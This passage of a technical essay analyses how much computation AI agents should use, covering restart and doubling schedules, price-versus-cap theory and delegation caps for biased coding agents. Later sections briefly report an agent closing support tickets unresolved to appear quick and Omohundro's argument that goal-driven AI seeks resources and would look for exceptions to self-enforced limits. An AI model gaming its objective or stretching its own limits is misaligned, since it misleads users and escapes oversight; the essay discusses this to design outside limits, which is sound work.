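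When letters arrive at unpredictable times, a program can do better by running several procedures, from least to most accurate, and using the best result so far when the next letter comes. Suppose a quick procedure takes 1 second and is right 50% of the time, while a slow one takes 5 seconds and is right 90% of the time. The next letter is equally likely to come after 2 seconds or 10. The quick procedure alone sorts 50% of letters correctly and the slow one alone 45%, but running the quick one and then the slow one gives 70%. In Russell and Subramanian's simulations with 40 procedures, the best sequence did about 7% better than the best single procedure when six letters arrived per minute. Making the arrival times more variable barely affected the sequence. So a program can handle variation in the time available without judging its own progress, provided it always has a usable answer.

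The designer needs good estimates of how well each procedure works. Russell and Subramanian considered procedures learned from examples. If each procedure is within $\epsilon$ of the best for its running time, and the designer's estimates are within $\epsilon_q$ of the truth, the resulting program falls short of the best by at most $\epsilon + 2\epsilon_q$. If a correctly sorted letter is worth 1, an $\epsilon$ of 0.02 and an $\epsilon_q$ of 0.01 would lose at most 0.04 per letter.

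The designer now faces the regress, since searching for the best program takes effort and has to stop somewhere, but that effort can be spread over every decision the program will make. A month of design work may be reasonable for a program that sorts a billion letters, though it would be absurd for sorting just one. The search may still be too hard, and Russell and Subramanian expect strict bounded optimality to be difficult to achieve for agents with many possible programs.

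### Learning a stopping policy in advance

One way to carry out the designer's search is to let a program practise. The learning method of Callaway and colleagues, described earlier, estimates the value of a computation $c$ given beliefs $b$ as

$$\widehat{\text{VOC}}(c,b) = w_1\,\text{VOI}_1(c,b) + w_2\,\text{VPI}(b) + w_3\,\text{VPI}_{\text{sub}}(c,b) - w_4\,\text{cost}(c)$$

$\text{VOI}_1$ is the one-step benefit, $\text{VPI}$ is the value of perfect information, and $\text{VPI}_{\text{sub}}$ is the value of perfect information about only the part of the problem that $c$ concerns. The first three weights are between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The weight on cost is at least 1, because one computation may lead to others that add to the cost. The agent performs the computation with the highest estimate and stops when no estimate is positive.

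During training, the program tries different weights on thousands of practice decisions and looks for those with the best average result after subtracting a penalty for the computation used. It therefore does most of its learning about how to decide before it faces a real decision.

Callaway and colleagues tested the method on choices among two to five actions with unknown success rates, where each computation simulated one action. It achieved 99.1% of the best possible score, compared with about 91% for the one-step rule and only about 30% for always computing as much as possible. A standard deep-learning method, which had to learn without the formula, reached about 88% despite having more than five times as much practice.

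Callaway and colleagues also tested whether the method was still worthwhile after counting the time it used. In their scenario, an emergency manager has 24 hours to decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado. Failing to evacuate a city that suffers heavy damage is 20 times as bad as evacuating a city. The manager can use a supercomputer to simulate the tornado's effect on one city at a time. Choosing the next simulation took about 1 millisecond with 10 cities and 3 milliseconds with 30, but they cautiously counted it as 3.6 seconds. If a simulation takes an hour, the manager can then finish 23 instead of 24. The method still led to better evacuation decisions than dividing the simulations evenly among the cities.

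If each choice took 15 minutes, the manager would have time for only 19 simulations. In further tests, Callaway and colleagues found that choosing carefully still helped as long as a simulation took much longer than choosing one. A language-model agent that rereads a long record to assess its progress may not meet this condition, because the assessment can take as many tokens as the next step.

In the tornado test, the method chose which simulations to run within a fixed allowance, so the test does not show how well it decides when to stop in such a setting. The method also needs an exact model of what each computation might reveal, and a coding agent has no such model for reading another file. Even with a model, the time to calculate $\text{VPI}$ exactly grows exponentially with the number of unknowns.

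### Why no predictor is always right

No amount of training can produce a perfect judge of whether a computation will finish. The proof goes back to Alan Turing's work in 1936. Suppose a predictor could correctly determine whether any program will ever stop. Someone could then write a program that runs the predictor on its own code and loops forever if the prediction is that it will stop, but otherwise stops. The predictor would be wrong about this program either way, so it can't exist. Lipman gives this result as a reason for his model to include procedures that never stop, since an agent may not be able to recognize them.

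If we ask only whether a program will finish within a million steps, we can find out by running it for that long. But the same trick rules out a predictor that always answers correctly in far fewer steps, because a program could run the predictor on itself and, with steps to spare, do the opposite of what it predicted.

These proofs rule out only general methods that never make a mistake. A predictor could still be right about almost every program people write, or give useful probabilities. For example, it is easy to predict that a program that reads each of 100 files once will finish. Researchers therefore need to measure how well an agent can forecast its own runs.

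### Restarting instead of judging progress

An agent can give up on a slow web search and try again, as in the earlier example, without any self-assessment, and the same method can work for a whole run. A Las Vegas algorithm is a randomized program whose answer is always correct but whose running time depends on luck. Suppose a run takes 1 step with probability one half and otherwise 1,000. Running it to the end takes 500.5 steps on average. Restarting it with new random choices after each step takes 2 on average, because each attempt has an even chance of finishing in one step.

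More generally, let $T$ be the running time and $F(t)$ the probability that a run finishes within $t$ steps. Restarting every $t$ steps until a run finishes takes an average of

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\min(T,t)]}{F(t)}$$

steps. The numerator is the average length of an attempt, and $1/F(t)$ is the average number of attempts. In the example, restarting every 10 steps takes 5.5 / 0.5 = 11 steps on average, and restarting every 100 takes 101. Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman proved in 1993 that if $F$ is known, no restart strategy beats using the best single limit every time.

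Whether restarts help depends on how running times vary, not just on their average. A run that is equally likely to take any number of steps from 1 to 1,000 also averages 500.5, but restarting it every 100 steps raises the average to 950.5. Such a run gets closer to finishing with every step, and restarting loses that progress. In the earlier example, a run still going after 1 step has another 999 to go, so a new attempt is much more promising.

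Restarts also require each attempt to be independent of the last. Suppose half of all bugs take a coding agent 1 step to fix and the other half take 1,000, however often it tries. A single run on a randomly chosen bug has the same distribution of running times as before, but restarting after each step would now never fix the hard bugs. Telling these two situations apart requires running the agent several times on the same bug.

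Finally, something has to recognize when an attempt has succeeded. A coding agent can run tests, but faulty code sometimes passes them. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of producing a correct fix, and that all correct fixes and 10% of incorrect ones pass the tests. Each attempt then has a 10% chance of producing a correct fix that passes and a 9% chance of producing an incorrect one that passes. If the agent restarts until a fix passes, about 47% of the fixes it delivers will be wrong.

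Restarting also clears the record that a language-model agent has to reread, but the agent loses whatever it learned about the code. Since agents' token use can vary widely even between runs on the same task, restarts may sometimes be worth that loss.

### A restart schedule for unknown running times

The best limit depends on the distribution of running times, which is usually unknown. Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman designed a schedule that works without it, using limits of

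$$1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, \ldots$$

Each time the schedule has used a limit twice, it makes one attempt with double that limit. In the example with running times of 1 or 1,000, this takes about 2.2 steps on average, compared with 2 for someone who knows the distribution.

The schedule works because it divides its time evenly among short and long limits. The first 15 attempts include eight with a limit of 1, four with a limit of 2, two with a limit of 4 and one with a limit of 8, so each limit gets up to 8 steps in total. Whatever the best limit is, a fair share of the time soon goes to a limit close to it. The number of different limits grows only with the logarithm of the total time, so if the best strategy takes $\ell$ steps on average, this schedule takes at most about a constant times $\ell \log \ell$. *Faster Motion Planning via Restarts* (2025), which applies restarts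 to robot motion planning, notes that no schedule can improve on this bound in the worst case.

Records of past runs can help fit a schedule to particular tasks. *Restart Schedules for Ensembles of Problem Instances* considers how to choose one schedule for a set of problems whose running times may follow different distributions. It gives methods for calculating a nearly optimal schedule when those distributions are known, learning one from training data, and adapting the schedule as new problems arrive. Whoever sets limits this way relies on knowing how long such tasks usually take, and the program doing the work does not have to assess itself.

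### Doubling the limit

Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues (2002), in *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors*, distinguish interruptible algorithms, which can return their best answer so far at any moment, from contract algorithms, which need to know in advance how long they have. A coding agent that gradually improves a working patch is interruptible. An agent that plans a rewrite to fill its 16 minutes is running a contract algorithm, and it may have nothing usable after 8. Contract algorithms are often easier to design, but they are inconvenient when the available time is unknown.

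Russell and Zilberstein proposed a simple solution in 1991. Run the contract algorithm with a limit of 1 minute, then start again with 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. When someone interrupts, return the answer from the longest attempt that has finished. The worst moment for an interruption is just before an attempt ends:

| Limit of the current attempt | Minute at which it ends | Longest attempt finished before then | Time used, divided by that attempt's length |
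|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 3 | 1 minute | 3 |
| 4 minutes | 7 | 2 minutes | 3.5 |
| 8 minutes | 15 | 4 minutes | 3.75 |
| 16 minutes | 31 | 8 minutes | 3.875 |

Someone who interrupts just before minute 31 gets an answer that took 8 minutes to produce. With advance notice, the program could have spent all 31 minutes on one attempt. Just before an attempt ends, the ratio of total elapsed time to the length of the last finished attempt is below 4, and it approaches 4 as the attempts get longer. The ratio drops to slightly under 2 when the attempt finishes.

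Zilberstein, Charpillet and Chassaing (1999), in *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms*, proved that no schedule on a single processor can guarantee a ratio below 4. The proof by Bernstein and colleagues, which covers any number of processors, is short when there is only one. Let $H_k$ be the total time used when attempt $k$ ends, and let $R$ be the highest ratio that the schedule allows. Attempt $k+1$ lasts $H_{k+1} - H_k$ minutes, and it supplies the answer until attempt $k+2$ ends. So

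$$H_{k+2} \le R\,(H_{k+1} - H_k)$$

Now let $P_k = H_{k+1}/H_k$, the factor by which the total time grows. Dividing both sides by $H_{k+1}$ gives

$$P_{k+1} \le R\left(1 - \frac{1}{P_k}\right)$$

Either these growth factors fail to shrink at some point, or they shrink forever and approach a limit. In both cases there is some number $c > 1$ for which $c \le R(1 - 1/c)$, so $R \ge c^2/(c-1)$. The right-hand side is smallest when $c = 2$, where it equals 4. Making each attempt 1.5 or 3 times as long as the last would give a worst ratio of 4.5.

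More processors reduce the loss, because they can work on several attempts at once. Bernstein and colleagues showed that the best possible ratio is about 2.6 with two processors and 1.4 with ten. The factor of four also assumes that each attempt starts from nothing, but Bernstein and colleagues point out that some algorithms can save information from one attempt to speed up the next.

Someone who sets hard caps can use the same method without knowing how much computation a task needs. Suppose a bug takes 17,000 tokens to fix, and the agent starts from scratch under each of five caps: 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. These attempts fail and use 31,000 tokens, and the next one succeeds after 17,000 more. The total of 48,000 is less than three times what the fix required. If the software instead pauses the agent at each cap and lets it resume, the only overhead comes from the pauses.

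A doubling schedule can also use a forecast of the interruption time without relying on it. *Competitive Sequencing with Noisy Advice* (2021) studies schedules that receive possibly false information, and evaluates them both when the information is correct and when an adversary has chosen it to do harm. For example, someone who expects an interruption at minute 31 can use the schedule above, in which a 16-minute attempt ends at exactly that time. The ratio is 1.94 if the forecast is right and stays below 4 if it is wrong. A small error can matter, though, because if the interruption comes at minute 30, the longest finished attempt is 8 minutes and the ratio is 3.75.

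Russell and Subramanian used doubling to build a program that works for any deadline. It runs the best program for a deadline of 1 unit of time, then the best for 2, then 4, and so on. On a machine four times as fast, it does at least as well as a program designed for the actual deadline, provided it receives a signal when that deadline arrives. If delay only makes the answer less valuable and nothing interrupts the program, doubling does not determine when it should stop. For this case, Russell and Subramanian give the program a target for the quality of its answer, which someone has to calculate from how quickly delay reduces the answer's value.

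### Two idealized agents

Theorists have designed general-purpose agents that ration computation in opposite ways. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter's AIXI considers every program that could be generating its observations, gives more weight to shorter ones, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, so Hutter also defined AIXItl, a version that works within fixed limits. Someone sets a maximum length $l$ for candidate programs and a maximum number of steps $t$ that each may take per action.

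Each candidate program proposes an action and estimates its reward. Before acting, AIXItl searches through proofs up to a set length to find programs that provably never overestimate their reward. It then runs each of these programs for up to $t$ steps and takes the action with the highest estimate. A program that hasn't finished by then gets an estimate of zero. Hutter proved that, by a certain measure, AIXItl does at least as well as any program within the limits that provably never overestimates its reward. But the time per action grows in proportion to $t \cdot 2^l$. Even with programs limited to $l = 100$ bits, there would be more than $10^{30}$ candidates.

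Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, first described in 2003, decides for itself how to use its time. It starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and another that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its own code, what its designer knows about the environment, and the reward it should obtain. The machine rewrites its code only after proving that making the change now would yield more expected reward than keeping the current code and continuing to search.

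This comparison is Schmidhuber's answer to the regress. The value of continuing to search already includes the chance of finding a better change later, and a change can affect any part of the machine, including how it searches for proofs. No separate level is therefore needed to decide how long to search. However, the machine misses every improvement it cannot prove worthwhile. Some useful changes may have no proof, since Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Others may have proofs that take far too long to find. Until it finds the first proof, the machine divides its time between working and searching as its designer programmed it to.

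## Theory: caps, prices and discretion for an agent that misjudges its needs

Restarts and doubling schedules don't depend on what an agent knows about its task. An agent that chooses its own amount of computation uses that knowledge, including any mistakes in it. Economists have long studied a similar problem, in which a manager must decide whether to restrict a subordinate who knows more about the work. One of their theories compares charging for a resource with fixing the amount, and another covers cases where charging is impossible.

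### Charging a price or fixing an amount

In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman compared two ways for a central office to control an activity such as a factory's pollution. The office can order a certain amount, or it can set a price and let the factory choose the amount. An office that knew every cost and benefit could get the same result either way. The methods differ when the factory knows something the office doesn't. A price lets the factory act on that knowledge, which an order doesn't, but the office then no longer controls the amount.

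Weitzman's extreme example is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Offering a price per flight would bring in the cheapest planes, but too few flights would be a disaster and extra ones would be useless. It is better to order the right number, even if some flights then cost more than necessary.

*Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent as a small firm that buys tokens at a "shadow price", which is the provider's charge plus the value of the time spent waiting. *Computational Challenges in Token Economics* (Wu and Deng, 2026) reports a proposal that agents should repeatedly decide where the next unit of computation is worth most, but objects that estimating those values during a run itself takes a lot of computation. Weitzman's model, however, was about factories, and applying it to an agent's choice of how many tokens to use is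 an inference, not an established result.

### When an agent's own choice beats a fixed amount

Suppose an agent pays $c$ for every thousand tokens and uses $q$ thousand on a task. Paying could mean a penalty during training, or an instruction that puts a value on tokens. The benefit of another thousand tokens is

$$b + \theta - \beta q$$

where $b$ is the benefit of the first thousand on an average task and $\beta$ is how quickly the benefit falls. The task's need, $\theta$, is positive for tasks that deserve more computation than usual and negative for those that deserve less, and it averages zero. Only the agent can estimate it.

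The agent should continue until another thousand tokens is worth exactly what it costs, which happens at $q^* = (b + \theta - c)/\beta$. Using some other amount $q$ loses $\frac{\beta}{2}(q - q^*)^2$. Someone who knows nothing about $\theta$ does best to fix the amount at $(b - c)/\beta$. This misses the right amount by $\theta/\beta$, so the average loss is the variance of $\theta$ divided by $2\beta$. An agent that acts on an estimate $\hat\theta$ misses by $(\hat\theta - \theta)/\beta$, so its average loss is the mean squared error of its estimate divided by $2\beta$. The agent's advantage over the best fixed amount is therefore

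$$\frac{\text{Var}(\theta) - \text{MSE}(\hat\theta)}{2\beta}$$

Letting the agent choose is better only if its forecasts are more accurate than guessing the average every time.

For example, let $b$ be 6 cents, $c$ 1 cent and $\beta$ 0.1 cents. The best amount is then 50,000 tokens on average. If $\theta$ has a standard deviation of 2 cents, the best amount has a standard deviation of 20,000 tokens, and always using 50,000 tokens loses an average of 20 cents per task compared with using the best amount for each task. An agent that typically misses the best amount by 10,000 tokens loses 5 cents. One that typically misses by 30,000 loses 45 cents, so it would do better to use 50,000 every time.

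An agent can fail this test even though its forecasts contain useful information. Suppose the forecasts have the same average and variance as the true needs, but their correlation with those needs, $r$, is only 0.4. Their mean squared error is then 1.2 times the variance of $\theta$, and the agent loses 24 cents per task because it takes its forecasts too literally. If it moved each forecast 60% of the way towards the average, it would lose 16.8 cents and do better than the fixed amount. For example, if it forecast that a bug needed 90,000 tokens, 40,000 more than average, it would use 66,000.

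With the best rescaling of this kind, the mean squared error is $(1 - r^2)\,\text{Var}(\theta)$, so the agent captures a share $r^2$ of the gain from perfect knowledge. At a correlation of 0.4 it captures 16% of the gain, and at 0.7 only about half. As with miscalibrated forecasts of success, someone else can do the rescaling if they have a record of the agent's past forecasts and what those tasks needed. Whether real agents' forecasts pass the test has to be measured.

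The formula is exact only if the benefit of each additional unit of computation falls in a straight line. Otherwise, the loss from a large miss might be more or less than its square implies. Weitzman justified a similar simplification by assuming that the uncertainty was small, which is doubtful for bugs that take anywhere from 5,000 to 500,000 tokens. The model also assumes that an agent given a fixed amount has to use all of it, whereas a hard cap would let the agent stop early.

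### When extra use does growing harm

So far, each token has cost the same. But if many agents share a set of machines, one agent's heavy use slows down the others, and the harm from each additional token may rise as the machines fill up. Suppose the true cost of another thousand tokens is $c + \gamma q$, while the agent still pays a constant price, chosen so that it uses the right amount on average. If its errors average zero and are unrelated to the task's need, its advantage over the best fixed amount becomes

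$$\frac{(\beta - \gamma)\,\text{Var}(\theta) - (\beta + \gamma)\,\text{MSE}(\hat\theta)}{2\beta^2}$$

An agent with perfect forecasts does better than the fixed amount only if harm rises more slowly than the benefit falls ($\gamma < \beta$). This is the mirror image of Weitzman's main result. If harm rises half as fast as the benefit falls, the agent's mean squared error must be less than a third of the variance for it to do better than the fixed amount. If harm rises faster than the benefit falls, accurate forecasts make things worse, because the agent responds fully to its own needs and ignores the growing harm to everyone else.

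A price that rises with use to match the harm would remove this problem, because the agent would then take the harm into account. Its forecasts would again only have to beat a constant guess. Weitzman left out such schedules because he thought them too complicated to administer, but software that counts every token could easily apply one.

Weitzman also found that prices work better when many independent producers share the work. Suppose harm rises twice as fast as the benefit falls, so a constant price is worse than a fixed amount for one agent that knows its needs perfectly. If more than two agents divide the same work and their needs vary independently, the price becomes better, because heavy use by some tends to be offset by light use by others. But if their needs rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.5 or more between any two agents, the price remains worse however many agents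 there are. This could happen at a company whose coding agents all work hardest just before a release.

Blockchains are a precedent for applying this theory to shared computing. Every transaction burdens the whole network, which has to keep a record of it. Digitopoly's *Buterin on blockchain transaction fee economics* (2018) describes how Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the blockchain Ethereum, used Weitzman's rule to ask whether a network should set a fee or limit the size of each block of transactions. His estimates seemed to favour a fee, although most blockchains limited the size. The economist Abdoulaye Ndiaye, in *Blockchain Price vs. Quantity Controls*, found that the case for fees is stronger when demand is uncertain and when it tends to be high while processing is cheap. If agents instead need the most computing when machines are busiest, that favours fixed amounts.

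Weitzman noted that companies almost never allocate resources internally by setting prices and letting each division maximize its profit. Ford and General Motors tried it on a small scale and gave up. Weitzman also thought that prices could fail badly in more situations than quantities could. In the model above, if the benefit of further computation falls very slowly, $\beta$ is small and a slight misjudgement of a task's need changes token use enormously. An agent is in this situation if it thinks each new attempt is about as promising as the last.

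### Discretion under a cap

A price affects how much an agent computes only if the agent takes it into account. A language model has no money of its own, and if its training rewarded success without penalizing token use, telling it the price may have little effect. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that an AI agent's choices can diverge from its user's wishes even though it has no interests of its own, partly because no one can fully specify an objective. For instance, an agent told to resolve support tickets quickly may close them unresolved.

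In the pricing model, an agent that acts as though tokens cost $p$ when they really cost $c$ uses $(c - p)/\beta$ thousand too many on every task. Economists call a steady difference like this a bias. Delegation theory is about how much freedom to give a well-informed but biased subordinate when the person in charge can restrict the choice but cannot pay for better decisions. Bengt Holmström posed the problem in 1977, and Melumad and Shibano characterized the best rules for a standard case in 1991. Alonso and Matouschek found the best rule for much more general cases in *Optimal delegation* (2008). When the two parties' preferences are close enough, the best rule lets the agent choose freely within an interval.

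In the standard case, a task's need is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, which could stand for 0 to 100,000 tokens. The agent knows the need exactly but wants to use 0.2 more. The loss is the squared difference between the amount used and the need.

With no limit, the agent always uses 0.2 too much and loses $0.2^2 = 0.040$. The best fixed amount is 0.5, which loses 1/12, or 0.083. Under a cap of 0.8, the agent gets the amount it wants whenever the need is below 0.6, and otherwise uses 0.8. The average loss is then

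$$0.6 \times 0.2^2 + \int_{0.6}^{1} (0.8 - \theta)^2\, d\theta \approx 0.024 + 0.005 = 0.029$$

where $\theta$ now stands for the need itself.

| Rule | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Fixed amount of 0.5 | 0.083 |
| No limit | 0.040 |
| Cap of 0.9 | 0.031 |
| Cap of 0.8 | 0.029 |
| Cap of 0.7 | 0.032 |
| Cap of 0.6 | 0.040 |
| Cap of 0.5 | 0.056 |

The best cap equals the average need of the tasks that reach it. Here that cap is 0.8, because tasks with needs from 0.6 to 1 reach it and their needs average 0.8. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) gives this condition in a general form. Setting the cap somewhat above or below 0.8 does little harm here, but a cap below 0.6 is worse than none.

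*Relational Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2004) explains why a cap works better than correcting every choice. If the person in charge tried to cut the excess computation on small tasks, the agent would exaggerate its needs, and its choices would reveal less about them. Allowing the excess on small tasks preserves that information. Near the top of the range, there are no larger tasks to lose information about, so a cap can remove some of the excess without that loss. The paper proves that unrestricted choice is never the best rule in its model, where needs have a known maximum.

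As the bias grows, the best cap falls. With a bias of 0.3, having no limit loses 0.090, more than the fixed amount loses, but a cap of 0.7 loses only 0.054. With a bias of 0.5, the best cap is 0.5. The agent would always choose at least that much, so it always uses 0.5, and giving it discretion is no better than fixing the amount.

This theory assumes that the agent adapts to the rule. An agent that honestly reported its estimates but always overestimated its needs by exactly 0.2 would need no cap, because someone could subtract 0.2 from each estimate to get the right amount. A cap is useful when the agent would respond to this correction by asking for more, or when nobody knows how large its error is on a particular task.

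The standard case also assumes that the agent knows the need exactly. Suppose instead that its estimates, after proper rescaling, have a correlation of 0.5 with the true needs and are spread evenly from 0.25 to 0.75, and that it still wants 0.2 more than it estimates. The remaining uncertainty adds 0.0625 to the loss under any rule. With no limit, the total loss is 0.103, worse than the fixed amount's 0.083. The best cap is now 0.55, which lowers the loss only to 0.081. Discretion therefore has almost no value when weak forecasts are combined with a moderate bias, although an agent with only one of these faults would do better than the fixed amount.

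### When the setter is unsure of the bias, or gives way

A person setting a cap may not know how biased the agent is. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) considers someone who doesn't know how needs vary, and knows only that the bias lies between zero and a given maximum. The rule with the best worst-case guarantee is the one for an agent with the maximum bias. It is more complicated than a plain cap because it includes an element of chance. *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* finds that one cap for all agents is better than different terms for agents with different biases if the person setting it is sufficiently averse to large errors.

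*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) applies delegation theory to AI systems, though not to their use of computation. It proves that handing over every kind of decision makes sense only if the system's values nearly match the user's, but handing over one kind can make sense with less agreement. In the paper's example, someone who thinks rain is 50% likely must decide whether to accept a bet on it. An AI system estimates a 60% chance of rain whenever it is going to rain and 40% whenever it isn't. The system is badly underconfident and will refuse some good bets, but letting it decide is never worse than relying on the 50% estimate. By the same reasoning, a user could let an agent decide when to stop reading code without also letting it decide what to buy.

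A cap also requires the person in charge to stick to it. An agent with a bias of 0.2 that uses 0.5 has revealed that the task needs only 0.3, so the person in charge may be tempted to cut the amount. Suppose that the agent instead has to request an amount, and the person in charge grants whatever then seems best. An agent that anticipates this will inflate its requests, so they show only whether the need is above or below 0.1. The person in charge then grants either 0.05 or 0.55, for an average loss of 0.061, which is better than the fixed amount but worse than no limit. Alonso and Matouschek cite a 2002 result by Dessein showing that full freedom beats case-by-case approval for many distributions of need. The argument applies only to agents that make strategic requests, since case-by-case approval works well when requests are honest.

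If whoever sets the limits can't commit to a cap, the best arrangement in Alonso and Matouschek's model is to let the agent choose from a limited number of amounts, such as small, medium and large.

A menu with a gap can also be useful when the agent must put in effort to find out what a task needs. Ball and Gao study an agent whose investigation either reveals the exact need or fails. If the agent can always fall back on an amount that suits the average task, it has less reason to investigate. When its bias is small, the best rule therefore combines a cap with a ban on amounts close to that fallback. A coding agent might be allowed up to 30,000 tokens or between 80,000 and 200,000, so it would have to find out whether the bug was small or large. This would work only if its training or instructions gave it a reason to choose correctly.

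### Agents that stop too soon

If the agent in the standard case wants 0.2 less than each task needs, its average loss is again 0.040, and a cap cannot lower that loss and may raise it. The best remedy in the model is a minimum of 0.2, which lowers the loss to 0.029, as the cap of 0.8 did for the opposite bias.

Laussel and Long studied politicians whose preferences voters don't fully know. They found that a constitution should set a minimum and a maximum and let the politician choose within that range, which should be wider when the situation the politician will face is harder to predict. An agent that sometimes gives up early and sometimes runs too long presents a similar problem.

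A minimum is harder to apply to an agent than to a government's budget. Software can reject any answer given before the agent has used 20,000 tokens, but the agent could use them to repeat itself. Requiring a particular piece of work, such as running the full set of tests before declaring a bug fixed, comes closer to serving the minimum's purpose in the model.

### Who should enforce the limit

Delegation theory assumes that the agent can't exceed the cap. An agent can exceed an advisory budget, and a biased agent has a reason to do so on exactly the tasks where the limit matters.

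Omohundro (2008) gives a more general reason to put enforcement outside the agent, arguing in *The basic AI drives* that advanced AI systems with almost any goal will tend to acquire resources and use them efficiently. As LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* explains the idea, better hardware increases what a system can work out, and basic resources such as time and energy can serve almost any goal. An agent could therefore seek more computation to fix bugs, win at chess or trade shares, even if nobody had trained it to value computation for its own sake. If it also enforced its own limit, it would have a motive to find exceptions.

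The tendency to use resources efficiently does not solve this problem. An agent whose only goal is a working patch would avoid wasting tokens that could help with the patch, but it would not count another million as wasted if they slightly improved its chances, because the user's bill is not part of its goal. But the argument is about systems that pursue goals consistently, and it does not show how strong the tendency is in any particular coding agent or how high the limit should be.

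The main objection to outside limits is that they do the most damage on the tasks that need the most computation. In the standard case this damage is small, because the cap of 0.8 leaves even the largest task only 0.2 short, which is no worse than the 0.2 too much the agent would otherwise have used. But real tasks may have no clear maximum. Suppose that fixing a bug takes 50,000 tokens on average, that needs follow an exponential distribution, with many small and a few very large, and that the agent always uses 10,000 tokens too many. A cap of 150,000 stops the agent on about 6% of bugs, and those bugs need 190,000 on average. By the rule that the best cap equals the average need of the tasks that reach it, 150,000 is too low. Every other cap is also too low, because in this distribution the bugs that reach a cap need an average of 40,000 tokens more than it allows.

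This conclusion assumes that the agent never exceeds the right amount by more than 10,000 tokens. Suppose instead that in one run in 1,000 it gets stuck and would use 10 million tokens before anyone noticed. These failures alone would add an average of 10,000 tokens to every run. A cap of 500,000 tokens would reduce that average to 500 and would interrupt only about one in 18,000 of the other runs. An outside limit set far above what most tasks need can therefore guard against runaway use while interrupting few other runs. About 18 of every 19 runs that reached this cap would be stuck. If the software paused these runs instead of ending them, a person or a separate model could look for the one worth continuing.

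## Models of human thinking: do people stop at the right point?

Theory can't show how well real agents judge the amount of computation a task needs, but people make similar judgements all the time. A driver choosing between a bridge and a tunnel could spend an hour imagining the traffic on each, but usually thinks for a moment and picks one. Psychologists test whether people stop thinking at about the right point by comparing what they do with what an ideal thinker with the same limits would do.

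### Resource-rational analysis

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, set out this method, which explains human thinking as a good use of limited time and mental effort. Gershman, Horvitz and Tenenbaum had proposed a similar approach in 2015 under the name computational rationality. The standard is the one that Russell and Subramanian set for computer programs, applied to the brain. Of all the mental strategies $h$ that a brain can carry out, the best one for a situation is

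$$h^* = \arg\max_{h}\ \big(\mathbb{E}[u(\text{result})] - \mathbb{E}[\text{cost}(h)]\big)$$

where $u(\text{result})$ is the worth of the decision that the strategy leads to. The cost is an opportunity cost: time and attention that go into one decision are not available for the next.

The method has five steps:

1. Describe the problem that the mind is solving, and its ideal solution.
2. Assume which mental operations people can use, what each one costs, and how much a more accurate answer is worth.
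3. Work out which strategy makes the best trade-off between accuracy and cost.
4. Compare that strategy's choices and response times with people's.
5. Where they differ, revise the assumptions and repeat, or stop if the assumptions are already realistic.

The second step matters most. Researchers might assume that people can count and recall memories but can't apply the laws of probability exactly, that each operation takes a certain time, and that working memory is small. Under such assumptions, the best strategy is often a simple rule. Suppose someone choosing among seven gambles wants to win at least $5, and the second gamble always pays between $5.50 and $9.75. They may take it without looking at the remaining five. For some problems in which looking takes time or money, the best possible strategy is to take the first option that is good enough.

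Lieder and Griffiths think that the equation is mostly solved beforehand, through evolution, childhood development and learning, and that people do not solve it before each decision. Similarly, a designer can choose a program that then runs without assessing itself.

### When one sample is enough

*One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) treats the mental operation as drawing a sample, which means imagining one way things might be. Likely possibilities come to mind more often than unlikely ones. The driver might picture the bridge jammed and the tunnel clear, and take the tunnel.

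Earlier experiments suggested that people draw very few samples. In one, participants predicted the total baking time of a cake that had already been in the oven for 45 minutes. The middle answer was close to the best possible prediction. But individual answers were spread out much as real baking times are, as if each person had thought of only one or a few cakes.

Vul and colleagues asked how much accuracy this loses. Suppose one of two options will turn out to be right, and the likelier one is right with probability $p$, which could be anything from 0.5 to 1 with equal chance. Someone who draws unlimited samples always picks the likelier option and is right 75% of the time on average. A single sample favours the likelier option with probability $p$, so someone who follows it is right with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which averages 66.7%. For someone who draws an odd number of samples,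 $k$, and goes with the majority, the average works out as

$$\frac{3}{4} - \frac{1}{4(k+2)}$$

Three samples give 70% and five give 71.4%. The first sample adds almost 17 percentage points to a blind guess, and all later samples together add about 8.

When time is limited, those extra points may not be worth having. Suppose acting on a decision takes 2 seconds and each sample takes 0.4 seconds. A right answer wins a point and a wrong one loses a point.

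| Samples per decision | Share right | Decisions per hour | Points per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1,800 | 0 |
| 1 | 66.7% | 1,500 | 500 |
| 3 | 70% | 1,125 | 450 |
| 5 | 71.4% | 900 | 386 |

With these rewards, Vul and colleagues found that one sample is best whenever acting takes less than about ten times as long as sampling. They speculate that the ratio is near ten in most laboratory tasks, where a trial lasts a few seconds and considering a possibility might take a few hundred milliseconds. More samples are worthwhile when they are quick or there are many options.

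Drawing a fixed number of samples is sometimes wasteful. If the first two of three samples agree, the third can't change the majority. Someone who stops as soon as two agree is right just as often as someone who always draws three, but needs only 2.33 samples on average. In the example above, this raises the hourly score from 450 to 491, still below the 500 for a single sample. If acting took 10 seconds, the best rule of this kind would beat the best fixed number by about 5%. Vul and colleagues compared two adaptive stopping rules with a fixed number across a wide range of sampling and acting times, and found that all three led to about the same number of samples and nearly the same score.

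A limit set in advance therefore loses almost nothing here. The odds vary greatly from one decision to the next, but further samples add little at almost any odds. When $p$ is near 0.5, no amount of sampling helps much, and when it is near 1, the first sample is nearly always enough. Extra samples help most when $p$ is around 0.7. Fixing bugs is a very different problem for a coding agent, because some bugs need a hundred times as much work as others.

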